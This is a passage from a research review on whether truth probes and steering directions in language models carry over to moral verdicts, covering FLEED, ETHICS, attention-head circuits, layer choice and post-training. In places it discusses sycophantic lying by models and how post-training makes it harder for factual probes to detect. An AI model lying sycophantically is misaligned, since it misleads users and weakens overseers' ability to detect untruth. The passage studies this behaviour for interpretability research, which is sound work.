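| A shared part plus separate parts | Above chance, by varying amounts | Some success on all, if the probe picks up the shared part |

These predictions assume that the labels record the same thing in every dataset, which is not true of the five parts of ETHICS.

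The third picture currently has the most support. The endorsement study found both a shared space and distinct directions in 13 models, and the moral directions in OLMo-2 have a common part that directions for matched non-moral concepts lack. But the shared space and the common part may not be the same thing, since the first concerns endorsement and the second concerns whether a text has moral content. The transfer failures that Xu and colleagues found are weak evidence for separate dimensions, because thresholds, templates and mismatched labels could each produce them.

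Even if a model had a single good–bad dimension, that wouldn't guarantee that a truth probe works on FLEED's verdicts, because knowing how bad an action is doesn't tell you whether a verdict on it fits. The virtue part of ETHICS is closer to a truth test than its name suggests, because its labels also record whether a description fits. A factual probe that detects fit should work on virtue items even when the trait is a vice, while one that detects goodness should tend to reject "cruel" as a description of a cruel act.

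FLEED's format would extend easily to the other parts of ETHICS. A justice scenario could end with "This is unfair" or "This is not unfair", and a virtue scenario with "This is honest" or "This is not honest". Running the existing factual probes on these verdicts and reporting AUROC for each part would show whether the probes' success depends on the everyday scenarios.

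## Does steering along one direction shift the other kind of judgment?

The closest experiments each test only half of this question. Ying and colleagues steered a model along truth directions but measured only its factual answers. Other researchers steered models along moral or evaluative directions and measured verdicts, grammar ratings or price estimates, but not whether the models judged plain statements to be true. These experiments show that models use some directions for many kinds of judgment, though those directions seem closer to good versus bad than to true versus false.

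### Why a readable direction may not matter to the model

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The later layers use only the first number to choose an answer. A probe that reads the second number would classify every statement correctly, but changing that number would never change an answer.

Liga and colleagues found something similar in real models. They trained a classifier on the output of ten attention heads that matter for the model's verdicts, and it correctly identified which standard a phrase involves, such as morality or etiquette, 83% of the time. A classifier that used ten random heads did equally well, although removing random heads barely changed the verdicts.

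Researchers test whether a model uses a direction v by changing the hidden state h while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so h becomes h + αv. Ablation subtracts the component of h along v, as each round of INLP does.

Steering tests whether pushing hidden states along the direction v is enough to change the model's answers, and ablation tests whether its usual answers depend on v. But a large push can produce hidden states that no ordinary text would produce, so the answers may change for reasons unrelated to what v represents. Ablation can leave the answers unchanged even if the model uses v, because other directions may carry the same information.

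Steering also adds the same vector for every input, so it tends to move all the answers one way, for example towards "true", and doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

### What truth directions did to factual answers

Ying and colleagues steered the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with the general and domain-specific directions from their two-stage extraction. They used 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with verified answers, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer:

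diff = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

Steering at layer 15 along the domain-specific directions changed the log-odds of a correct answer by +0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction changed them by −0.07. If the model had favoured a correct answer by 10 to 1, these changes would make the odds about 10.5 to 1 and 9.3 to 1.

Both effects were largest on the questions where the model was already most confident, at about +0.10 and −0.11. They were minimal where it had favoured the wrong answer, so steering changed the model's confidence more than it corrected its mistakes. The effective directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more.

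The 14 domain-specific directions probably included an ethical one, because Ying and colleagues extracted them from FLEED, their sycophancy data and several older sets of facts. But they give no separate figure for its effect in the text. They say most domain-specific directions helped and the sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one, so the ethical direction could have helped, hurt or done nothing. They also didn't measure any moral outcome, so the experiment can't show whether any truth direction changes a moral verdict.

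Even if steering along the ethical direction improved factual answers, the result would be hard to interpret. In the 70B model, most domain-specific directions performed near chance on other kinds of statement. If one of them improved factual answers, the model might use that direction more widely than the probes suggest. But a push of the same size in any direction might also make an already unlikely wrong answer slightly less likely. Steering along random directions of the same length would help separate these explanations, but Ying and colleagues don't report doing this.

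The general direction's failure isn't strong evidence against a shared truth direction either. SimpleQA tests whether the model can recall an answer, while the probes learned to judge complete statements. Steering raised the probability of both answers, which could easily happen if it makes everything look truer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, or that it is a sum of specific directions and only the specific ones affect the output. A fairer test would ask the model to label statements as true or false. *From Directions to Cones* found several directions that reliably changed such labels.

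### One circuit for every kind of verdict

Liga and colleagues tested whether models have separate machinery for moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few tokens, and five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of them. The final set contains the 227 pairs that the annotators understood as intended:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
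| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after steady rain or after severe drought |

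On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8. The prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs, which Liga and colleagues call normative, averaged 0.2.

Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed prompts consisting of each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. A model's preference for the better phrase was that phrase's score minus the other phrase's score.

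Liga and colleagues searched for the attention heads behind this preference by running the model on the worse phrase, replacing one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measuring how much the score changed. They did this for every head and divided each effect by the total across all heads. Without that division, most heads would have seemed specific to moral judgment, because nearly every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on the neutral pairs in an earlier search.

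That search picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most tied to moral judgment. On the new pairs, those heads accounted for a similar share of the effect on moral judgments as on other normative judgments. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) when it didn't.

The models' preferences also depended partly on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative ones when the prompt contained "morally". On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

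Liga and colleagues describe the heads as a general evaluation circuit. The circuit is not limited to judgments about people's conduct. In prompts without the word "morally", the heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on phrases about winning or losing a raffle as on the normative pairs.

They found a steering direction with similarly broad effects. They averaged the hidden states separately for the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the normative pairs, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result at the last token, three quarters of the way through the model. This raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40% to 240% of the original difference between the two phrases in a pair. The directions computed from moral and normative pairs were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94.

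The push raised the scores of both phrases in a pair. Suppose a model gives comforting the child 0.3 and mocking the child −0.1. A push equal to that difference would raise the scores to 0.7 and 0.3, so mocking would score as well as comforting did before. The direction therefore makes both good and bad conduct seem better, without improving the model's ability to tell them apart.

Liga and colleagues added the direction at the token where the model predicts its next word, fairly late in its processing. Some of the increase could also come from making words like "good" and "right" more likely, whatever the phrase means, rather than from changing the model's judgment.

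Steering had only small effects specific to morality. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing or altering a direction associated with moral words reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and had less effect or none on other pairs. Steering along another direction, the average for moral phrases minus the average for normative ones, made models more likely to call something a moral matter. But it lowered evaluations of every kind, not only moral ones, so a direction for moral subject matter is not the same as one for moral verdicts.

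None of this tests factual truth. The epistemic pairs come closest, but they concern how well somebody reasons. For example, verifying a statistic is better than trusting it blindly, even if the statistic is correct. One control does involve a plain factual question. Liga and colleagues asked models which of two options contained a given word. Removing the ten heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads did, so the circuit doesn't seem necessary for every correct answer. But looking up a word is much easier than judging whether copper is a gas, so this result provides little evidence about truth directions.

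### How moral content distorts grammar and price ratings

A model that uses much of the same processing for different judgments might also confuse them. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they added an object to each sentence at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Morality was therefore almost unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second.

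Human raters kept morality and grammar apart, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings. Many models did not:

| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Grammar rating with human grammar rating | Price rating with morality | Price rating with retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
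| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The figures are correlations, and morality means the average human rating of the action. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.29. Morality mostly distorted the other ratings rather than the reverse, since the models' moral ratings closely matched human ones and hardly depended on grammar or price.

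Price is the more relevant case because what a watch costs is a fact, but the comparison is less clear-cut than the one for grammar. The models rated whole sentences, so their ratings may have reflected the worth of the action as well as that of the object. Cho and colleagues also used retail prices as the standard and did not ask people to estimate prices from the same sentences. The moral content might have influenced people's estimates too.

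To test whether the moral direction caused the distortion, Cho and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones. Ordinary ablation along this direction did not reliably change moral ratings, so they subtracted twice as much:

h′ = h − 2 (v · h / v · v) v

This reverses the component along v rather than removing it, so a hidden state on the good side ends up equally far on the bad side. In the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the reversal reduced the correlation with human moral ratings on a separate set of scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. It also made grammar ratings more accurate, and at the best layer it raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern.

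Cho and colleagues interpret this as the effect of removing moral information, but reversing a signal doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's price rating is p + 2m, where p is the true price, m is the morality of the action, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. The rating's correlation with the true price is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If all the moral influence ran through v, reversing it would give p − 2m, which has the same correlation with the true price.

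The improvement makes sense if only part of the influence runs through v. If half of it does, ordinary ablation leaves p + m, with a correlation of 0.71. Reversal cancels the two halves, leaving p, with a correlation of 1.0. Other directions would still carry much of the moral signal after ordinary ablation, which would help explain why it was unreliable. An experiment that removed one truth direction and found no change in moral verdicts could miss a real effect for the same reason.

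Reversing the moral direction didn't affect ratings of animals' sizes, the temperature of US states or the wetness of different kinds of weather. This is limited evidence that the direction matters for values and not for facts in general, because animals and states vary little in morality. The reversal may have moved all of their hidden states by similar amounts, which would leave the correlations unchanged. A stricter control would be to ask the model for the size of an object in the same moral sentences, where a good or bad action could distort the answer.

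### Factual test scores after moral steering

Researchers who steer moral judgments sometimes also check whether the model can still answer factual questions. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a questionnaire about that concern shifted steadily as the steering got stronger. The team also tested the steered models on MMLU exam questions and report that the models kept their abilities at relative steering strengths up to 0.20.

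This result is weak evidence that moral and factual judgments are separate, because a multiple-choice test would probably miss a shared direction. If steering makes all four answers to a chemistry question seem truer, the model has no reason to switch from B to C. These directions also don't separate right from wrong, so there is little reason to expect them to act like a truth direction.

The steering method in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) has a similar problem. The paper gives models dilemmas with a reason to break a moral rule, such as saving hostages. Changing a detail, for example by making the hostages the decision-maker's family, usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. Steering could increase or decrease this sensitivity. Because the steering direction concerns how much context affects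 a judgment, a factual test after steering would mainly measure side effects. To test for a shared truth direction, researchers would need to steer a model towards a particular moral verdict and check whether its factual judgments also change.

### Spillover in proportion to alignment

As with the endorsement directions, pushing a hidden state along one direction also moves it along any other direction that overlaps with it. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether this overlap affects a model's answers. They built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each from ten pairs of opposites. They pushed the hidden states of a word like "piano" along one axis and asked the model to choose between the two ends of another. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the push shifted the model's answers more when the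 two axes were more closely aligned.

They intervened only at the tokens of the word being rated, not where the model chooses its answer, so steering couldn't directly make a particular answer word more likely. The steering experiment of Liga and colleagues may have this problem. Spillover was much weaker in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but steering also had a much weaker effect on the intended axis. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't show that the axes are more separate in the larger model.

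True–untrue is one of the 32 axes, but Kozlowski and Boutyline plot all pairs of axes together and report the overall relationship, giving no figure in the text for how much steering along true–untrue shifts good–bad. Such a figure would need careful interpretation, because a word like "piano" isn't true or false. People asked to rate it on a true–untrue scale have to judge something like authenticity or reliability. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out a trustworthy–untrustworthy scale because it was too similar to true–untrue. Trustworthiness is also a moral quality, so the true–untrue axis could align with good–bad even if the model represented the truth of statements separately.

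Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test with 33 axes in Llama 3.1 8B while the model adopted a political persona. Across 1,056 combinations of a steered axis and a rated axis, alignment correlated with spillover at 0.59 under one persona and 0.74 under the other. Alignment therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the variation in spillover. They did not steer with their truth and morality probes.

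These results mean that steering along the factual truth direction would shift moral verdicts somewhat even if moral judgment had its own direction 60 degrees away. Such a shift therefore would not prove that the two share a single direction. It is more useful to compare the size of the shift with the effect of steering along the moral direction itself.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether steering a model along a direction learned from plain facts changes its moral verdicts, or whether steering it along a direction learned from moral verdicts changes its judgments of plain facts. FLEED already has the materials for both tests, since it includes factual statements and moral verdicts, and its probes give a direction for each.

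To test the effect of factual truth on morality, researchers could show a model an action followed by a verdict, add the factual direction at the verdict's tokens, and ask whether the verdict is true. The wording of the verdict and the question both need to vary, because several unrelated effects could otherwise look like transfer. Suppose the model answers yes or no to four questions about the same action:

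| What the added direction carries | Is "This is wrong" true? | Is "This is wrong" false? | Is "This is acceptable" true? | Is "This is acceptable" false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the verdict | More yes | Less yes | More yes | Less yes |
| Goodness of the action | Less yes | More yes | More yes | Less yes |
| A tendency to say yes | More yes | More yes | More yes | More yes |

If the direction carries only truth or only goodness, the two questions about "This is wrong" are enough to identify which. If it carries both equally, the two effects cancel and neither answer changes. The questions about "This is acceptable" would reveal such a direction, because the two effects add up in those answers. Truth still can't be distinguished from consensus, since a direction for "most people would agree" would produce the same answers as a truth direction.

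To test whether steering along a moral direction shifts factual judgments, researchers would compute the direction from moral verdicts that fit the action and verdicts that don't, with equal numbers of "wrong" and "acceptable" in each group. They would then add it to the model's activations as it reads statements such as "Copper is a gas" and ask whether each is true or false. Using good and bad actions instead would probably produce a direction like the one Liga and colleagues found, which makes everything seem better. Moral steering could also affect factual judgments differently from how factual steering affects moral ones, as happened with morality and price.

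Both tests need control directions, because steering can have a large effect that isn't specific to the direction used. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen model and used it to steer a Llama model. Unwanted behaviour fell from 79 to 33 cases out of 115, but directions taken from other models failed every test of whether their effects were specific.

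Random directions of the same length as the steering direction may be too weak a control, because the FLEED hidden states vary in only a small fraction of their dimensions. A random direction therefore points mostly where ordinary text produces little variation. A stricter control would be a direction computed from the same statements with their true and false labels shuffled, then scaled to the same length. It would reflect ordinary differences between sentences but not truth.

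The result should compare the effects of the moral and factual directions after subtracting the average control effect from each. Suppose the moral direction adds 1.0 to the log-odds that the model calls a verdict true, the factual direction adds 0.6, and the controls add 0.1 on average. The factual direction then has 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, of the moral direction's effect. Steering the opposite way should lower the log-odds by a similar amount, at least for small pushes.

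Researchers could then remove the factual direction and test whether the model still distinguishes fitting verdicts from unfitting ones. If its accuracy fell much more than after removing a control direction, that would be good evidence that it uses the factual direction for moral judgment. If accuracy stayed the same, they would need to remove several factual directions before concluding that the model doesn't rely on them, because other directions could carry the moral signal.

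## How do the results change with layer, model size and training stage?

Little is known about whether a factual probe's success on moral verdicts depends on layer, model size or training stage. Ying and colleagues varied all three but give no separate moral scores for these comparisons in their text. The other evidence, from studies of facts alone or morals alone, suggests that the choice of layer matters a great deal, that factual truth directions become more general in larger models, and that moral directions form early in training and change later.

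Models have different numbers of layers, so the fairest way to compare them is by depth as a percentage of the total. Layer 33 of 80, for example, is at 41%. The first stage of training, pretraining on ordinary text, produces a base model. Post-training then includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, and preference learning, which trains it towards the replies that people or other models prefer.

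| Study | Models | Best depth | Effect of size | Effect of training stage | Tests factual-to-moral transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3B to 70B, Qwen 7B and 14B | 41% in Llama 3.3 70B, middle layers in the others | Similar pattern in 8B and 70B | Post-training weakens transfer from facts to sycophantic lies | Yes, but not in the training-stage result |
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 38% in the 13B model | Better transfer in larger models | – | No |
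| Bao and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3.1, 7B to 70B | 33% to 41% | Better transfer to negated facts in more capable models | No truth direction before training | No |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama and Gemma, 2B to 9B | Early for simple facts, late for arithmetic | – | – | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Six models, 4B to 72B | About 65% | Higher accuracy, but transfer still fails | – | No |
| Liga and colleagues | 14 models, 1B to 14B | Verdict forms at 53%, or 67% with "morally" | Same pattern at every size | Small changes | No |
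| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | OLMo, 1B and 7B | No clear peak | Similar at both sizes | Moral directions form early in pretraining | No |
| *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* | 13 models, 7B to 72B | – | Same structure across the range | Supervised fine-tuning reshapes the moral subspace | No |

### Facts near 40% depth, moral verdicts later

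Three teams used different methods to choose a layer for reading factual truth, and all chose one about 40% of the way through the model. Marks and Tegmark copied hidden states from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement, to see which copies changed the model's answer. This led them to layer 15 of 40 (38%) in Llama 2 13B. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where the average hidden states for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This was layer 12 of 32 (38%) in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 33 of 80 (41%) in Llama 3.1 70B. Ying and colleagues chose the layer where probes transferred best between kinds of statement, which was also layer 33 in Llama 3.3 70B. Transfer peaked at middle layers in their other models too.

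The best layer also depends on how much work a statement takes to check. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about single cities almost perfectly from layer 4 (13% depth). At layer 12 (38% depth), a probe trained on equations with one operation still had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new equations of the same kind. Statements that require counting through a list of five or six cities also became separable only in later layers, and no single layer was best for every task.

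A probe can work well in an early layer without relying on a general truth direction. At layer 7 (22% depth), the direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 they accounted for about a third each, and the general direction dominated after that. A factual probe at 20% depth might therefore fail on moral verdicts even if factual and moral statements share a truth direction halfway through the same model.

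The moral results suggest that probes work best at somewhat later layers. Xu and colleagues report that probes transferred best between different kinds of moral question at about 65% depth in every model they tested, such as layer 52 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In deeper layers, probes became more specialised and transferred less well. But their plots compare only four depths (1%, 25%, 65% and 94% in the smallest model), so the true peak could be well before or after 65%. In the two largest models, transfer changed little between 25% and 65% depth, a range that includes the 41% depth used by Ying and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also give the peak for Gemma 3 4B as layer 16 of 34, which is 47% depth rather than 65%.

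Liga and colleagues measured where in the model a verdict forms, rather than where a probe works. They used the same swap between better and worse phrases as in their search for attention heads, but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer. The earliest layer at which this recovered half of the difference between the model's two answers was at 53% depth when the prompt ended in "is" and at 67% when it ended in "is morally". In a 32-layer model, these would be about layers 17 and 21.

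The subject of the judgment made almost no difference to the halfway layer. Without "morally" in the prompt, moral pairs had the same halfway layer as pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence in 11 of 14 models. With "morally", the layer was the same in seven models and differed by at most one in six of the other seven. Adding "morally" to the prompt therefore shifted the halfway layer more than changing the subject from morality to etiquette did.

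It is doubtful that models process morality later than facts. Xu and colleagues and Liga and colleagues examined the token where the model is about to answer, while the factual studies mostly examined complete statements. The later layers in those two moral studies may therefore reflect the model preparing an answer. FLEED's moral verdicts are complete statements, and Ying and colleagues could already separate fitting from unfitting ones with an AUROC above 0.95 at 41% depth.

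Transfer between the FLEED types declined in the last layers of both base and post-trained models, but more sharply in base models. One possible reason, which Ying and colleagues did not test, is that late layers mainly prepare the next token and keep less information about the preceding statement. The difference in transfer between base and post-trained models could therefore be large at 90% depth but much smaller at 40%.

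The best layer may differ from one kind of transfer to another. In most models, transfer between FLEED and sycophantic lying peaked in both the middle and late layers. Layer 33 was best on average across the statement types, but it may not have been best for transfer from facts to morals.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Researchers often test a probe at many layers and report the best score. This inflates the result, because the best layer is partly the one where chance errors happened to help. For a probe that detects nothing, the AUROC on m positive and n negative examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

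√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 50 examples of each kind, the score of a probe that performs at chance (0.5) has a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the errors at 16 layers were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would average 1.77 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.60, and a useless probe would look like one that transfers weakly. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their probes make similar errors.

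The number of test examples matters much more than the number of layers. With 2,000 examples of each kind, roughly the size of FLEED's moral set, the same useless probe would reach only about 0.52 at its best layer. Ying and colleagues also chose their layer by averaging over many transfers, which reduces the effect further.

Layers can also differ for real reasons, and then the best layer's score is a poor guide to a typical layer's. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measures how much more of a dilemma's direction comes from the two concerns in conflict than from unrelated ones. The difference was 0.074 using each dilemma's best layer and 0.052 averaged over all layers, so picking the best layers made the effect look about 40% larger. The effect was still clearly above zero when averaged over all layers.

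The same bias affects other choices, such as which attention heads to study. Liga and colleagues chose heads for their large effect on one set of moral pairs, and these heads looked more specific to morality on those pairs than on new ones. The researchers therefore ran their main tests on pairs they had not used to choose the heads.

The cleanest way to test transfer from factual to moral statements is to choose the layer using factual statements alone, then test the moral statements once. Ying and colleagues would probably have chosen the same layer, 33, this way. Bao and colleagues' method, which used only factual statements and no transfer scores, also selected layer 33 in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B. The exact match is partly luck, since Ying and colleagues tested only every fifth layer, but it is good evidence that they did not choose the layer based on the moral scores.

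### Do larger models share more between facts and morals?

The idea that truth directions are more general in larger models comes from the later version of *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes of Llama 2. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers grouped mainly by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. Probes also transferred better to new datasets in the two larger models.

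A similar progression occurred across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned. The right angle, which looked like evidence against a single truth direction, came from layer 12 of 40. Comparisons between model sizes can therefore mislead if the models are probed at different points in this progression.

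The choice of layer may have affected the trend that Bao and colleagues found, in which probes trained on plain facts transferred to negated facts on more topics in more capable models. They probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general direction and the negation-sensitive one about equally strong. A few layers later, a probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to negated ones. Some of the 8B model's failures may therefore come from the layer rather than the model's size.

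On moral questions, probes were more accurate in larger models but still transferred poorly to questions about virtue. Xu and colleagues found that probes peaked at roughly 83% to 93% accuracy on the kind of question they were trained on in models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and at up to about 95% in the largest models. But transfer to virtue questions was almost as poor in Qwen 2.5 72B as in the 7B version. Part of that failure probably comes from how ETHICS labels virtue, and there is no reason to expect a larger model to overcome that part.

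Xu and colleagues also argue that large models use their extra layers to refine moral distinctions, because accuracy stopped improving by about layer 20 in the small models but kept rising until layer 60 in Llama 3.3 70B. Most of that difference disappears when layer position is measured as a share of the model's total layers. Layer 20 is 59% to 71% of the way through the small models, which have 28 to 34 layers, and layer 60 is 75% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80.

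Other moral results hardly changed with size. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied responded similarly to moral and other normative judgments in models from 1B to 14B parameters. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the directions for six moral concerns were distinct but overlapping in both the 1B and the 7B model.

None of these studies shows factual-to-moral transfer rising with model size. Ying and colleagues found a similar transfer pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but two models are too few to establish a trend, especially without exact moral scores. They searched every layer of the smaller models but only every fifth layer of the largest, which gave the smaller ones slightly more chances to score well.

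Vaddi and Vaddi's scores for predicting models' own errors are weak evidence of a size trend. Transfer from general knowledge to morality was best in the two largest of their five models, but the higher of those two scores rests on very few test items. The five models also come from five different developers, so differences in training could explain the gap. Transfer from morality to general knowledge shows almost no size trend.

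### What forms during pretraining

Truth directions come from the model's training, not from the probe. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. The probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements, compared with 1.0 for the same probes on the trained model.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* followed moral directions through early pretraining, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from step 0 to step 36,000. Before training, probes for the six moral concerns were at chance and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06. Similarity rose to 0.18 at step 1,000, 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, while accuracy rose to 73%, 87% and 97%. After that, similarity slowly fell to 0.29 and accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%.

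The study concludes that the arrangement of moral directions forms well before accuracy levels off. This overstates the result, because similarity peaked at step 5,000, when accuracy was already 97%. The early rise in similarity is also hard to separate from the rise in accuracy. When a probe performs near chance, its direction is mostly noise, and two noisy directions in a 2,048-dimensional space will be almost at right angles whatever the model represents. As the probes improve, they pick up any overlap that was already there, which raises the measured similarity.

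Still, moral distinctions are present before a model is trained to act as an assistant. Xu and colleagues could predict the answers to most kinds of moral question with 80% to 90% accuracy in the base version of Gemma 3 4B. None of these studies tracked both factual and moral directions through the same saved versions of a model, so they can't show whether the two form together or only overlap later.

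### What post-training changes

Post-training seems to adjust moral directions rather than create them. Yu and colleagues found that directions representing moral concerns already exist in base models and that post-training changes them selectively. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that base models also contain a shared subspace for endorsement under different moral systems, and that supervised fine-tuning, not the preference learning that follows, reshapes it. If so, the example replies that developers choose may affect a model's moral directions more than later judgments about which replies are better do.

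The components that produce moral verdicts also stayed broadly the same after post-training. Liga and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributed to moral verdicts in seven base models and their post-trained versions. These contributions correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the two versions in six of the seven pairs, and at 0.78 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The ten heads most associated with moral judgment changed more. Eight of the ten were the same in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and six in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only two to five in the five smaller pairs. Liga and colleagues gave the post-trained models plain text instead of the chat format these models normally use, which could hide some of the changes.

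The clearest evidence that post-training changes truth directions comes from sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues found that factual probes detect it less well after post-training. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B to 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. They suggest that post-training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of untruth, which might help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic.

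The size of this effect depends on how the researchers trained the probes. In the Qwen models, the difference between base and post-trained versions appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages large probe weights. The Llama comparison also seems to use the stronger setting. With the weaker setting from the main experiment, probes trained on FLEED scored about 0.55 on sycophancy in the post-trained 70B model, instead of 0.62. Some of this 0.07 gap may come from the training statements, but the gap is more than half as large as the difference between the base and post-trained models.

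The drop from 0.74 to 0.62 between the base and post-trained models shows that post-training can change how well a factual probe transfers to another kind of judgment. However, the comparison appears to leave out the moral verdicts, so it isn't direct evidence about transfer from factual to moral statements.

Post-training could make factual probes work better or worse on moral statements. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on replies that are both accurate and morally acceptable, which might bring the factual and moral directions closer together. It might also give moral judgment more directions of its own, for example through training on when to refuse a request. Ying and colleagues already have FLEED and the base and post-trained versions of each model, so they could test this by reporting the factual-to-moral scores for each version separately. They would need to check any difference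 at several layers, with more than one probe setting, and with a moral prompt that doesn't depend on the chat format, which base models handle less reliably.

All of these models are open-weight, because outside researchers need access to hidden states to train a probe, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. The largest, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, date from 2024, so they are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026. Poulis and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in larger models or in models trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models could share either more or less between factual and moral judgment, and there are too few size comparisons to predict which.

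## Do the results hold for contested moral claims and adopted viewpoints?

No experiment has tested whether a factual probe works on contested moral verdicts. In the closest experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues told models to respond as a liberal or a conservative. A truth probe and a separate morality probe both shifted towards the adopted viewpoint. They may have shifted for the same reason, but the paper doesn't compare them.

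Most transfer tests, including FLEED's, use moral items that nearly everyone agrees on, such as the verdict that a theft is wrong. On these items, the fitting verdict is also the one that most people, the model, and almost any character the model played would give.

On a contested question such as gun ownership, a liberal and a conservative character would give opposite verdicts, and there is no agreed correct answer. Researchers therefore can't score a probe for accuracy, but they can change the viewpoint the model adopts and see whether the probe's output changes with it.

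### Truth and morality under political personas

Kozlowski and colleagues trained their truth probe on statements from a set of 9,192, based on Wikipedia articles about uncontroversial subjects, and kept 1,840 for testing. The statements come in pairs that differ by a small edit, such as calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. The morality probe's training data came from 8,000 first-person actions, also in matched pairs. Both probes read the last token before the model replies and were trained without a system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation.

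Each probe has three versions. The first is a logistic regression on the whole hidden state. The second uses eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The third combines the hidden states of hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "false" for truth or "fair" and "evil" for morality. This third version is less able to rely on differences in wording between the true and false training sentences.

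The contested items are 360 factual claims on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity, and 300 first-person actions on 30 topics, including abortion and labor unions. They come in opposing pairs, with one item for each political side. GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each item, so the labels reflect expected opinion, not correct answers.

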